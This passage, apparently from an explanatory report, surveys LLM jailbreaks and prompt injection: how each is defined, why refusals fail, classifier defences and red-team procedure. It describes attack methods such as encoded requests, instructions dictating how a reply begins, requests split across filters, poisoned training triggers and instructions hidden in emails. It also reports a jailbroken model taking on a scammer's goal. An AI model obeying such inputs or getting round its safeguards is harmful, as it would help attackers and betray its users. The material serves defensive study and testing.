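The formal definition makes clear what a tester has to specify, but it leaves some hard questions open. It does not specify which prompts are harmful, so someone still has to choose P, usually based on a policy. It also treats the model as a function with one reply for each prompt, although a real chatbot's replies vary. Liu and colleagues allowed for this by sending each combination of question and jailbreak prompt five times.

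Conversations also complicate the formula. T turns one prompt into another, but some attackers send many messages and choose each one after reading the last reply. Xu and colleagues include these attacks in their survey, but the formula covers them only if we treat the whole conversation as a single prompt, even though the model wrote part of it.

### Five test cases

The definitions agree on the typical jailbreak, in which a user disguises a dangerous request and gets a useful answer, but they differ on less typical cases. The table shows the result of reading each definition literally, and "unclear" means that the wording supports either answer.

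| Case | Deng and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | MITRE | Vassilev and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model answers a forbidden request with no trick | No, though the reply breaks the policy | No | No | No | No |
| A user talks a shop's chatbot out of its assigned role but breaks no usage policy | No | Yes | Probably | Yes | No |
| A model wrongly refuses a harmless request, then answers a reworded version | No | Yes | No | Depends on the user's aim | No |
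| Someone retrains an open-weight model to comply | No | Unclear | Yes | No | No |
| A reply sounds compliant but is useless | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, as an attempt | No |

When a model answers a forbidden request that was asked plainly, that isn't a jailbreak under any of the definitions, because the user got past nothing. A tester who looked only at whether replies broke the usage policy would still count it as one. OpenAI's chatbots did this when they answered the plain questions about campaigning. It is more accurate to call this a missing safeguard. A red team should still report it, and it may be worse than a jailbreak, since anyone could get the answer without trying. The case is less clear when someone asks the same plain question fifty times until the model answers. If the model normally refuses, and the attacker is deliberately exploiting the variation in its replies, it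 seems fair to count that as a jailbreak.

**The shop chatbot.** Suppose a furniture shop's system prompt tells the model to discuss only furniture, and a customer persuades it to write a history essay. The provider's usage policy has nothing against history essays, and there is no harmful request to put into the formula as P. But Vassilev and colleagues explicitly count a system prompt as a restriction, and the broad wording of Liu and colleagues covers it too. (They also give a narrower version, limited to "safety and moderation features", which would exclude it.)

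If a customer gets a shop's chatbot to write a history essay despite its system prompt, it is better to call this a jailbreak. The shop set a limit and is paying for the essay, and a customer who can override one instruction in the system prompt may be able to override others that matter more. This use also fits the word's history, since not all of Apple's limits on apps were meant to prevent harm. However, a tester shouldn't count history essays and weapons instructions in one total, because readers couldn't tell what the total meant.

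In *Prompt injection* (2025), a collection of blog posts, the software developer Simon Willison gives the example of someone asking how to "kill" all the Apache processes on a server. The request is harmless, since Apache is a common web server program and killing a process means stopping it. If a model mistakes the question for a violent request, the user may have to rephrase it.

On a literal reading of Liu and colleagues, the user has circumvented a restriction. MITRE's wording is better because nobody intended the model to withhold advice on running a web server. The refusal was an error, and the user cleared it up. Counting such cases as jailbreaks would make a model with an oversensitive filter look easy to attack, when its fault is that it refuses too much. But it is hard to know whether a refusal was an error. Ernie's refusals to discuss campaigning could have been mistakes, or they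 could have followed an unpublished company rule.

MITRE counts changes to a model's parameters as jailbreaking, and notes that people share "uncensored" versions of models in public collections. This definition is close to the word's original meaning, since jailbreaking a phone also modifies the product. It also suits a catalogue for defenders, who have to deal with the altered model however someone made it.

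Vassilev and colleagues use a separate term, "fine-tuning circumvention", for further training that removes refusals. In the formal definition, the attacker changes the prompt while the model M stays the same, and Xu and colleagues assume that the attacker can't retrain the model. Keeping retraining separate is more useful for red-teaming because a jailbreak shows how a model responds to hostile input, while retraining shows how easily someone with a copy of the model can remove its limits, after which a plain request may be enough. An attacker who studies a model's parameters to design a better prompt, but doesn't change them, is still jailbreaking it.

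A model may agree enthusiastically and then give a useless reply that contains only generalities or invented steps. Deng and colleagues count this as a success because they check only whether the chatbot tries to answer a forbidden question, not whether the answer is correct. The formal definition excludes it if the reply fails to fulfil the intent of P.

The best test for a jailbreak depends on the claim someone wants to make. An attempted answer is enough to show that safety training failed to produce a refusal. To show that the model would help a criminal, the content has to be useful, and judging that may take an expert. Yu and colleagues sensibly score how likely a prompt is to get past the restrictions separately from how detailed the harmful reply is. If a tester must give a single verdict about danger, the stricter formal test is more defensible, though this leaves open how well judges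 apply it.

A definition that fits these rulings has to draw on both families. A jailbreak is an input, or series of inputs, that gets a model past a limit set by its design or by the provider's usage policy. "Gets past" implies that the model or its filters would normally have stopped the request. Retraining the model is not a jailbreak under this definition because it isn't an input. The model's "design" includes the shop's system prompt.

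### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

People often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably. Willison, who coined "prompt injection" in September 2022, has tried to correct this. He named it after SQL injection, an older attack on websites that paste a visitor's text into a database command. Without proper safeguards, part of that text can run as a command too.

Prompt injection works in a similar way. A developer might build a translation app by writing an instruction to translate into French and adding whatever the user types. If the user types a different instruction, the model may follow that one instead. Willison therefore calls an attack prompt injection only if the application joins trusted text from its developer with untrusted text from someone else. He uses "jailbreaking" for attempts to subvert the safety filters built into the models.

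He separates them mainly because the victims and the damage differ. In March 2024 he thought the most common risk from jailbreaking was embarrassment, when someone tricks a model into writing something awful and publishes a screenshot. Prompt injection attacks an application, so the damage depends on what the application can do. A translation app that starts talking like a pirate harms nobody. But an assistant that reads its owner's email might obey a message telling it to search for confidential sales figures and send them to a stranger, and the owner, who did nothing wrong, may never notice.

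The difference also affects what companies buy for protection. A detector trained on known jailbreaks might block a strange story designed to extract a napalm recipe, but it could easily let through the request about sales figures, which looks like ordinary office work and is dangerous only because of who wrote it. Willison worries that people who dislike safety filters will dismiss prompt injection as part of an argument about censorship, though even someone who wants a model with no filters doesn't want strangers to control their email.

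The argument about stakes is the weakest of these. It reflects the models of early 2024, when Willison hadn't heard of a real crime that depended on a jailbreak. The more a model can reveal about weapons or hacking, the more harm a successful jailbreak could do. Anthropic's biosecurity testers were already finding occasional expert-level answers in 2023. The argument about defences doesn't depend on which attack is worse.

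OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, classifies jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* defines prompt injection as a prompt changing a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways, which can include bypassing safety measures. Jailbreaking is the form in which the attacker's input makes the model disregard its safety protocols entirely. The classification follows almost automatically from this broad definition, because a jailbreak is an input that changes the model's behaviour in a way the developer didn't intend. Reporting on OWASP's position, SC Media describes jailbreaks as often the most visible type of injection, but says attackers more often rely on quietly planted text.

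A broad category has the advantage of giving developers one heading for everything that hostile text could do to an application. Prompt injection came first for the third year running in the edition of OWASP's list published in August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). OWASP recommends assuming that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions, and limiting what the model can do when that happens. This is good advice for an application with access to tools, whatever the attack is called.

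But the category is so broad that, in the magazine's account, a legitimate user's input can also count as prompt injection if it has an unintended effect. OWASP itself recommends different remedies for the two problems, which supports Willison's case for using two terms. Developers can reduce prompt injection with safeguards in system prompts and input handling, but preventing jailbreaks requires continual updates to the model's training and safety mechanisms.

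The academic papers of 2023 were closer to OWASP's view. Wang and colleagues call jailbreaking a specific variant of prompt injection, but this doesn't fit every method they describe for restricting a chatbot. A developer can put hidden instructions before the user's text, have a separate model review the text, or train the chatbot to refuse. Only the hidden instructions give an attacker a trusted prompt to override. A model with safety training and no system prompt can still be the target of a jailbreak, even though there is nothing to inject the user's text into.

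Willison's test has the opposite problem. Most chat products put a system prompt before the user's message, so an attack on one usually involves trusted and untrusted text in the same prompt, even if the attacker only wants to defeat the safety training. He admits that jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap a lot. Some products keep their safety rules in the system prompt, where prompt injection can remove them, and jailbreaking techniques can defeat AI systems meant to detect prompt injection.

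Vassilev and colleagues deal with the overlap by separating the attacker's position from the attacker's goal. A user who overrides the application's instructions carries out a *direct prompt injection*, which is also a jailbreak if the user aims to escape a restriction on outputs. The furniture shop's customer did both. In an *indirect prompt injection*, the attacker controls something the model will read, such as a web page or document.

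The indirect kind most needs its own name, so it is clearest to reserve "prompt injection" for instructions hidden in material a model reads, which make the model act against the person or application it serves. In a jailbreak, the person using the model is normally the one trying to get past its limits. Under this definition, the email about sales figures is a prompt injection and not a jailbreak, because the assistant does something its owner could legitimately have asked for. If the hidden message also had to get the model to do something it would otherwise refuse, the attacker would be using both.

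### Universal jailbreaks

A universal jailbreak is a single method that works across many forbidden requests. In the formal notation, one T succeeds for many different prompts P. An attack that works only for one question about one chemical is not universal, no matter how harmful the answer is.

Yu and colleagues describe the simplest form, in which the attacker's message consists of a jailbreak prompt and a question. The attacker can reuse the same prompt with different questions. The researchers collected 448 jailbreak prompts from websites and forums, wrote 161 questions that violated OpenAI's policy, and found that some of the prompts were universal. A published prompt of this kind is more worrying than a one-off success by a skilled attacker because other people can use it without understanding why it works.

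The fixed text doesn't have to be readable. Vassilev and colleagues describe computer-generated strings that attackers can attach to almost any request to make a model start agreeing. They also describe how someone who can tamper with the training data may plant a universal jailbreak in advance, by teaching the model to drop its restrictions whenever a chosen word or phrase appears. This attack does interfere with training, but the later user only needs to include that word or phrase.

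A method can also be universal without any fixed text. An attacker might use a second language model to rewrite each forbidden request in a new way. The prompts would differ but the procedure would be the same, and in the formal definition T can be a procedure. A developer who announces that nobody has found a universal jailbreak should therefore specify whether that means a reusable prompt or any reusable method, and how many requests the attack had to work on, because none of these definitions sets a minimum.

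A universal attack works across many requests, while a transferable attack also works on models other than the one on which it was developed. Deng and colleagues showed that prompts can transfer poorly. They gathered 85 existing prompts, many written for ChatGPT, and replaced its name with that of each rival service. The prompts had some success against OpenAI's chatbots, but Bard and Bing Chat were much more resistant, apparently because they had extra filters outside the model. Other attacks do transfer, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that this makes open-weight models useful to attackers. An attacker can develop a universal string on a model whose parameters are public, then try it on a commercial model that accepts only queries.

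## Why can a prompt get past a model's restrictions, and can the flaw be patched?

A model that refuses a dangerous request may answer it when it is put in another form. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two causes, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Both arise from how developers train models, so they could affect a model even if its programmers had made no mistakes.

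### Competing objectives

Pre-training teaches a model to produce likely continuations of text, and later stages teach it to follow instructions but refuse some of them. A prompt exploits these competing objectives if the model can refuse only by going against what the rest of its training strongly favours.

Someone can add a harmless-looking instruction about the form of the reply to a forbidden request. The model has learned to follow harmless instructions, so it starts its reply in that form. If refusals rarely followed such an opening in its training text, the most likely continuation is an answer to the request.

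The conflict is visible in the formula for RLHF, the training from human feedback that Anthropic tested in 2022. In the version OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, training adjusts the model to make this total as large as possible (in simplified notation):

reward − β × drift + γ × fit

The reward estimates how much human reviewers would like the reply. Drift measures how far the model has moved from its behaviour before this stage, and fit measures how well it still predicts ordinary text. The developer chooses the weights β and γ. Without the last two terms, the model could learn strange replies that score well but make little sense. However, these terms also work against refusals wherever earlier training made them very unlikely. Wei and colleagues therefore argue that a bigger model or more data won't remove the conflict.

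### Mismatched generalisation

Pre-training text includes many languages, file formats, codes and styles, while safety training uses a much smaller and more uniform set of examples. A model's abilities may therefore carry over to more kinds of new input than its refusals do.

If a model learned a rare cipher from web pages, but the forbidden requests in its safety training were all in plain English, it may be able to read and answer a forbidden request written in the cipher.

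More capable models can be more exposed to this problem. When Wei and colleagues put forbidden requests into a common text encoding, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unclear replies 91% of the time, mostly because it couldn't decode the requests. GPT-4 could decode them, and it answered 34% of them.

### The 2023 experiment

Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods, including a control that sent each request unchanged, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They took 16 forbidden requests from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and adapted another 16 from attacks written by Anthropic's crowdworkers. They labelled each reply by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear. The table shows the share of requests that got an on-topic answer.

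| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Request sent unchanged | 3% | 0% |
| Instruction about how the reply should begin | 22% | 0% |
| The same, with a neutral beginning | 6% | 0% |
| Rules that exclude the usual wording of a refusal | 25% | 16% |
| The same rules reversed | 0% | 0% |
| Request in a text encoding | 34% | 38% |
| Most successful combination of methods | 94% | 84% |
| At least one method worked | 100% | 100% |

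The researchers then tried the three best attacks on 317 requests they had not looked at while designing the attacks. At least one of the three worked for 96% of the requests on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude.

The best evidence for competing objectives is that the attacks on GPT-4 lost most or all of their effect once the instructions no longer discouraged a refusal. The evidence for mismatched generalisation is less direct, because outsiders could not inspect the training data to confirm that it lacked encoded requests. The researchers accepted any on-topic answer without checking its accuracy, so the 100% figures show that the restrictions failed, but not that the answers were dangerous.

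The developers had used requests like these 32 to guide the models' safety training. The models had evidently learned to refuse them when they were worded plainly, but the refusals did not extend to the same requests in other forms.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two causes a hypothesis and considers the specific reasons for failures poorly understood. It refines the account by looking at which domains of language each stage of training covers. This is useful because "mismatched generalisation" can otherwise explain any successful attack after the fact. Testing the idea requires specifying in advance which kinds of input the safety training missed.

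The survey by Xu and colleagues broadly supports both causes. It attributes the success of many hand-designed attacks to models' general tendency to be helpful and follow instructions, and it separately groups attacks that exploit gaps in training data or weak handling of some languages. It also covers attacks in which a program uses a model's internal calculations to search for a string of characters that works. Wei and colleagues' account explains these less well, since neither cause predicts which string the search will find.

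Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, tested mismatched generalisation on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They combined three familiar techniques, reasoning that safety training had covered each one but not the combination. One technique alone succeeded in 14.3% of cases, and all three together succeeded in 71.4%.

This is weak support. The researchers wrote 70 prompts, but the percentages are shares of subject areas, one out of seven and five out of seven. One pair of techniques worked as well as all three together. The attack also used an educational pretext, which the same paper gives as an example of competing objectives, so the result can't show which cause was responsible.

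Some recent results look very different from those of 2023. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model had complied with none of an outside partner's harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, with or without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. But the partner tested the model together with its filters, so the result doesn't show whether safety training now extends to everything the model can do.

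### Why there is no line of code to fix

Programmers can usually trace an ordinary software flaw to a specific place in the code. With SQL injection, for example, a programmer can find the line that passes a visitor's text to the database unchecked, add a check and confirm that the attack no longer works. The rest of the program normally behaves as before.

A tendency that a model learned in training depends on a vast number of parameters rather than a single line of code that can be corrected. Those parameters also support the model's other abilities, and researchers understand the tendency mostly by trying inputs and reading the outputs. More training can make bad replies rarer, but it may also change unrelated replies, and no test can cover every possible wording.

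Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI systems have "unpatchable" vulnerabilities. Many of the best-known ones have no known fix. Their main example is a picture altered to make a program misidentify an object, a problem researchers have studied for more than a decade with little progress.

They point out that computer security has a few problems of this kind too, such as Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions it will need next and starts on them early. Attackers can use traces of this work to read data that should be secret. Guessing ahead is a large part of what makes these processors fast, so manufacturers can't simply remove it. The industry patches particular attacks where possible, makes others harder to carry out, and adds more layers of defence.

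The comparison is a good one because a language model is both useful and vulnerable largely because it follows instructions in almost any form. But engineers understand how Spectre works, whereas nobody can list the inputs that would jailbreak a given model. Developers also replace their models often, so they have repeated chances to train the next one differently. Wei and colleagues suggest building human values in from the start of pre-training. "Unpatchable" is thus a fair description of the flaw given what developers can do now, but nobody has proved that it will stay true.

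Sinha and colleagues advise red teams to treat an unpatchable weakness as a class, like an entry in the CWE list, and each specific attack as an instance, like a CVE. "Requests hidden in an encoding" would be a class, and one prompt that works on one model would be an instance. A developer who blocks the prompt could then mark that instance as fixed without claiming to have solved the wider problem. Sinha and colleagues also recommend preparing for longer delays before publication, since a fix may take a long time or never come.

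Sorting attacks this way will be harder than sorting software flaws. CWE classes mostly describe the programmer's mistake, while jailbreak families usually describe the form of the prompt, such as role play or encoding. Two prompts that take different forms may exploit the same weakness.

### Retraining, filters and monitoring

Developers can collect successful attacks and train the model to refuse them. Anthropic had apparently done this with harmful role play before Wei and colleagues tested Claude v1.3, since every role-play attack failed on it, including some that worked on GPT-4. Retraining can therefore block one kind of attack, at least in the forms that researchers tried. But Claude also refused a harmless request in the same role-play format, and other kinds of attack still worked. Xu and colleagues write that retraining adds little computation once the model is running, but developers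 have to repeat it for each model.

Developers also put classifiers around the model, smaller AI systems that label text as acceptable or harmful. An attacker then has to get past both the model's refusals and the classifiers. In June 2026, after a researcher shared apparent jailbreaks of Fable 5, Anthropic said that overcoming the model's refusals does not switch off the classifiers, according to SecurityWeek. Wei and colleagues had warned that a filter less capable than the model might miss a request that only the model could decode. They argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect.

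Account monitoring looks for misuse across many requests, often after the model has replied. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find attacks that no single message would reveal. It thinks preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and costly enough to detect before anyone uses them at scale. *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, made a similar point about classifiers. Sharma said the question was how much effort a jailbreak would take, because enough effort deters many people.

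Attackers can learn from what a safeguard blocks. For one group of flagged requests, Anthropic at first hid when a safeguard had acted, because people can probe a visible safeguard. It soon apologised and made the interventions visible, according to a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. The change let both ordinary users and attackers see when a safeguard had affected their work.

### Testing Anthropic's classifiers

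Anthropic calls its filters constitutional classifiers because it trains them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what to allow. For instance, the rules permit help with chemistry homework but not with making chemical weapons. The first version used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output.

To test it, Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts and tried them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without classifiers, 86% succeeded, so safety training alone stopped few prompts of this kind. Adding classifiers cut the success rate to 4.4%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that they increased computing by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries.

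Attackers later found ways to exploit the separation between the two classifiers. Some split a request into innocent-looking pieces for the model to reassemble. Others got answers in coded language that made sense only alongside the question. These tricks also made the model less competent. On a difficult science test, one cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 49%, and another cut it to 32%.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the successor, which checks the question and answer together. While the model writes, a "linear probe" calculates a weighted sum of the model's internal values and converts it into a score for how harmful the exchange seems. The probe costs almost nothing to run because the model has already computed those values. If the score passes a threshold, as it did for about 5.5% of traffic, a separate classifier built from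 a small Claude model reads the exchange. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the final score is too high, the system blocks the reply. The probe partly meets the demand for parity. It uses the large model's processing of the prompt, so it may detect a disguised request that a smaller model couldn't decode.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs by asking people to find one method that would get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

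| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Relative computing cost | Real queries flagged for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

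The final design needs much less computing, and Anthropic estimates that it adds about 1% to the computing required to run a large model. It would refuse one query in 2,000, or 0.05%. Some of those refusals would be correct, so the rate of wrong refusals should be lower. The 0.05% refusal rate is far below the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its original system, but slightly above the rates for the two intermediate designs.

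The gain in security is less certain. Attackers spent about 1,700 hours on the final design, and none found a method that got detailed enough answers to all eight questions. But if the final design had been no better than the oldest one in the table, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of producing one or none (treating the attempts as independent). According to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design, using automated tools and considerable effort.

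### Patching a jailbreak in 2026

Those classifiers covered only weapons of mass destruction. Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When they flagged a request, a less capable model answered it. At launch this happened in just under 5% of sessions, and Anthropic admitted that some of the flagged requests were harmless.

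Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on the model because Amazon researchers had found a way past its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for everyone and trained a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

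This was about as close as a developer can come to patching a jailbreak, but the new classifier targeted one technique and flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests than before. A high blocking rate is also weaker than a fix. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, unless account monitoring caught them first. The stakes seem to have been low in this case, since Anthropic found that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report and said that the few replies that still got through lacked enough detail to help an attacker.

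Developers can improve a classifier without retraining the main model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff rewrote the rules to allow more harmless uses, consulted experts, produced new training examples and retrained the classifier. They then checked that it still generally caught dangerous requests. In testing, the change reduced the biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%, although professional research in fields such as virology remained blocked.

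Even this approach may not fix some jailbreaks. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale that lets reviewers rate a jailbreak as more severe if it exploits a fundamental ability of the model and will take a long time to patch.

### Open-weight models

Filters and account monitoring do not constrain someone who runs their own copy of an open-weight model. Further training can also undo the model's safety training. In 2023 Qi and colleagues found that training a model on harmless examples could break its refusals, according to a blog post by yongzx, *"Emergent misalignment" vs "Jailbroken models"*. A business that adapts an open-weight model to its own work may therefore weaken the model's refusals by accident.

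Sinha and colleagues point out that the developer of an open-weight model can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. The developer can publish a safer version, but nobody has to switch. Ordinary software patches also depend on users to install them, but those users generally want the protection, whereas the person running an open-weight model may be the attacker.

A company that offers an open-weight model as an online service can add classifiers, and even a probe, since it has access to the model's internal values. These safeguards limit what its customers can do but don't affect anyone else's copy. One developer's safeguards also don't restrict its competitors. According to SC Media, Anthropic predicted in June 2026 that other companies could release models as capable as Fable 5, but with fewer protections, within six to 12 months.

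A developer who wants a lasting limit on an open-weight model has to build it in before release. One option is to remove dangerous material from the pre-training data, which leaves less for a user to uncover.

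## How is a red-team exercise on a language model carried out?

A red-team exercise on a language model follows much the same stages as one on a network. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published on 20 October, divides the work into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. The manual covers models, the applications built on them, and AI agents, which take actions on a user's behalf. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described each phase in July. The manual was then a draft open for public comment, so some details may have changed.

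Suppose a furniture shop has a support chatbot that answers questions about deliveries. The chatbot can look up orders in the shop's database, and it must never show one customer's records to another. The shop hires a red team to find out whether an attacker could get the chatbot to reveal another customer's records.

### Planning

The team and the shop first agree on an objective and rules of engagement. The objective is to obtain another customer's address or order history. The shop fills a copy of its database with fictitious customers so the team never handles real people's data. Under the rules, the team may attack through the chat window and any other text that outsiders can write and the chatbot reads, but the payment system is off limits.

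Setting an objective is harder for the developer of a general-purpose model, which people will use for almost anything, than for a shop with one obvious secret to protect. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) recommends giving each area of testing a starting hypothesis that answers "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" OpenAI's staff usually choose the first areas because they know the model's early test results, and outside testers then narrow or widen the selection.

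Microsoft's red team starts with the real-world harm that could result and works backwards to the ways an attacker might cause it. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) find in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that this produces more useful results than starting with a list of attacks. The team also considers what the model can do and where it is used. A small model that can't read a text encoding doesn't need testing with encoded requests. A given model poses far more risk when it summarises patients' records than when it helps someone write a story.

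The team also has to choose whether to test the bare model or the finished product. The shop's team needs the product, because the bare model has no customer records to reveal. A developer can test at several points before and after release, and Ahmad and colleagues compare four of them.

| Version | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model without safeguards | Testers can spot new abilities early enough to influence later training | The model is harder to use and may not show everything it will eventually be able to do |
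| Unreleased model with some safeguards | Testers can try its refusals and the abilities that later training added | The final product will have different safeguards |
| Unreleased model with safeguards in and around it | Testers can attack some of the outer safeguards too | Account monitoring and policy enforcement may be missing |
| Released product | Testers meet everything a user would meet | Users already have access when the results arrive |

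How testers access the model affects what they find. A programming interface lets them send many prompts automatically, while the ordinary product shows them what a customer would see. OpenAI has also used a platform that displays several replies to the same prompt side by side.

Then someone has to choose the testers. A company's own staff may be the only option when the model is secret or there are legal obstacles. Outsiders have less reason to go easy on the product, and may know things the staff don't. When choosing testers for DALL-E 3, an image generator, OpenAI gave more weight to experience of misinformation and bias than it had for GPT-4. In July 2026 Microsoft described a similar effort, the External Red Team Alliance, to involve universities, researchers and regional experts (Siva Kumar, 2026, *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*).

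Ahmad and colleagues point out that many outside testers have research or business interests of their own, and that an early look at a new model could give them an unfair advantage.

NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* distinguishes security red-teaming, which usually requires a security background, from content red-teaming, which requires ethicists, lawyers or other specialists to help judge the model's replies. The shop mostly needs the security kind, because anyone reading the transcript can tell that a leaked address is a breach of confidentiality.

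### Reconnaissance and mapping

During reconnaissance, the team learns how the target behaves and what protects it. For example, NeuralTrust describes working out which family of models a product uses from how it refuses unsafe requests. The shop's team opens an ordinary customer account, asks the chatbot what it can help with, and notes how it refuses requests. If some refusals vary in wording and others are always identical, the identical ones probably come from a separate filter.

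The team next maps the attack surface, meaning every point where someone could reach or influence the system. It marks where data flows, where trusted and untrusted material meet, and which safeguards separate them. It then checks which threats from published lists, such as MITRE's ATLAS, apply at each point, and draws up a test plan from the results.

The shop's chatbot reads its system prompt, the customer's messages, product reviews and the results of database searches. Strangers can write the messages and the reviews. The map also includes a lookup tool, a small program that takes an order number from the model and returns the order. Nobody at the shop remembers whether the tool checks who is asking.

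Microsoft's red team uses a standard set of headings to describe an attack. The table applies them to the shop.

| Heading | Meaning | The shop |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model or product under test | The chatbot and its lookup tool |
| Actor | The person the team imitates | A dishonest customer with an ordinary account |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | The stages of the attack, the methods and the exact steps | Asking about an order that belongs to someone else |
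| Weakness | The flaw that makes the attack possible | The tool may not check who placed the order |
| Impact | The harm that follows | A stranger learns where a customer lives |

The actor can also be a user with no hostile intent. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user comes across it by accident than when an attacker works to produce it. At the shop, the same weakness could show a stranger's address to an honest customer who mistyped an order number.

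### Exploitation

The shop's team now starts its attacks, following the order in the guide from Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, which puts tests of individual prompts before attacks on the whole system. The team first asks the chatbot for a fictitious customer's address, then asks again while pretending to be a member of staff. The chatbot refuses both times.

The team then gives someone else's order number and asks when the order will arrive. The model passes the number to the lookup tool, which returns the whole record, and in 6 of 20 attempts the chatbot confirms the delivery address. To test whether the chatbot will obey text written by a stranger, the team also posts a product review containing a harmless instruction, which the chatbot does not follow.

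Simple attacks like the one with the order number are typical of what works in practice, according to Bullwinkel and colleagues. Many academic papers study attacks that use a model's internal calculations to search for an effective input, but these take a lot of computing and usually require full access to the model, which most commercial products don't give. Microsoft's testers often do as well or better with prompts they write by hand, especially when they combine several weaknesses. In one operation, they made requests in a less common language to learn the names of a product's internal functions. They then hid instructions in material the model would read, got it to write a program that called those functions, and ran the program to extract private user data.

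### Persistence and impact

In the persistence phase, the team tries to make an attack's effects outlast the conversation by corrupting an agent's memory or tools. It also tries to push the system into actions it shouldn't be able to take. The shop's chatbot keeps notes on each customer's preferences. The team gets it to save a false note and finds the next day that the note still influences replies, but only in the same account. An attempt to obtain a refund fails because the chatbot has no tool for issuing one.

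The team then assesses the damage a real attacker could have done. Each successful reply reveals only one address, but the shop numbers its orders in sequence, so an attacker could work through the numbers and collect thousands of addresses. The team rates the finding as severe because of this numbering, which is separate from the language model.

### Reporting and remediation

According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI commonly asks testers to record the prompts and replies, the type of problem, a risk rating, and the reasons for it. NeuralTrust adds that results should be reproducible and clear to executives, engineers and compliance staff. The draft manual recommends measures such as the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that succeed.

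The shop's report should list two faults separately. The model disclosed an address, and the lookup tool gave the model an address it should never have received. A stricter system prompt would make the leak less common. The second fault is in the software around the model, so it can be fixed in code. If the tool returned only the logged-in customer's own orders, this leak would stop whatever the model wrote.

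During remediation, the shop adds the check, and the team repeats the attack to confirm that it fails. The draft manual pairs each successful attack with a way of detecting it, so the shop also sets an alert for any account that asks about many different orders. Finally, the shop adds the attack to the automatic tests it runs whenever it changes the software.

Developers of general-purpose models often have to decide first whether a finding is a fault. After a campaign, OpenAI checks each example against its policies, and if none applies, it considers writing a new policy or changing how the model should behave. Testers of GPT-4o, which can hold spoken conversations, found that it sometimes unintentionally imitated the user's voice. OpenAI then developed safeguards and tests to detect any departure from the voices it had chosen for the model.

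OpenAI also turns testers' prompts into larger automated tests. Testers of DALL-E 3 found gaps in its handling of misleading, sexual and self-harm images. OpenAI gave GPT-4 some of their prompts as examples, and it generated many more. A GPT-4 classifier then checked whether the language model that prepares requests for DALL-E 3 had refused or adequately rewritten those that broke the rules.

Such tests stay useful longer than the original report, which starts to go out of date as soon as the developer changes the model. The public may never see the full report. Feffer and Sinha, who compared six exercises from public accounts, noted that companies don't disclose all their methods.

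### What Microsoft found in 100 products

Between 2021 and October 2024, Microsoft's AI Red Team carried out more than 80 operations on more than 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe five cases in detail.

| Target | What the team did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A model that reads images and text | Placed forbidden instructions on an image | The model often complied, though it usually refused such requests as typed text |
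| An advanced language model | Jailbroke it into accepting a scammer's goal and connected it to speech software | The team had a working demonstration of an automated phone-style scam |
| A chatbot | Played users in distress, including one grieving and one considering self-harm | The team began writing guidelines with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine |
| An image generator | Requested scenes such as a secretary talking to a boss, without stating anyone's gender, 50 times per prompt | Staff labelled the people's genders by hand to look for stereotypes |
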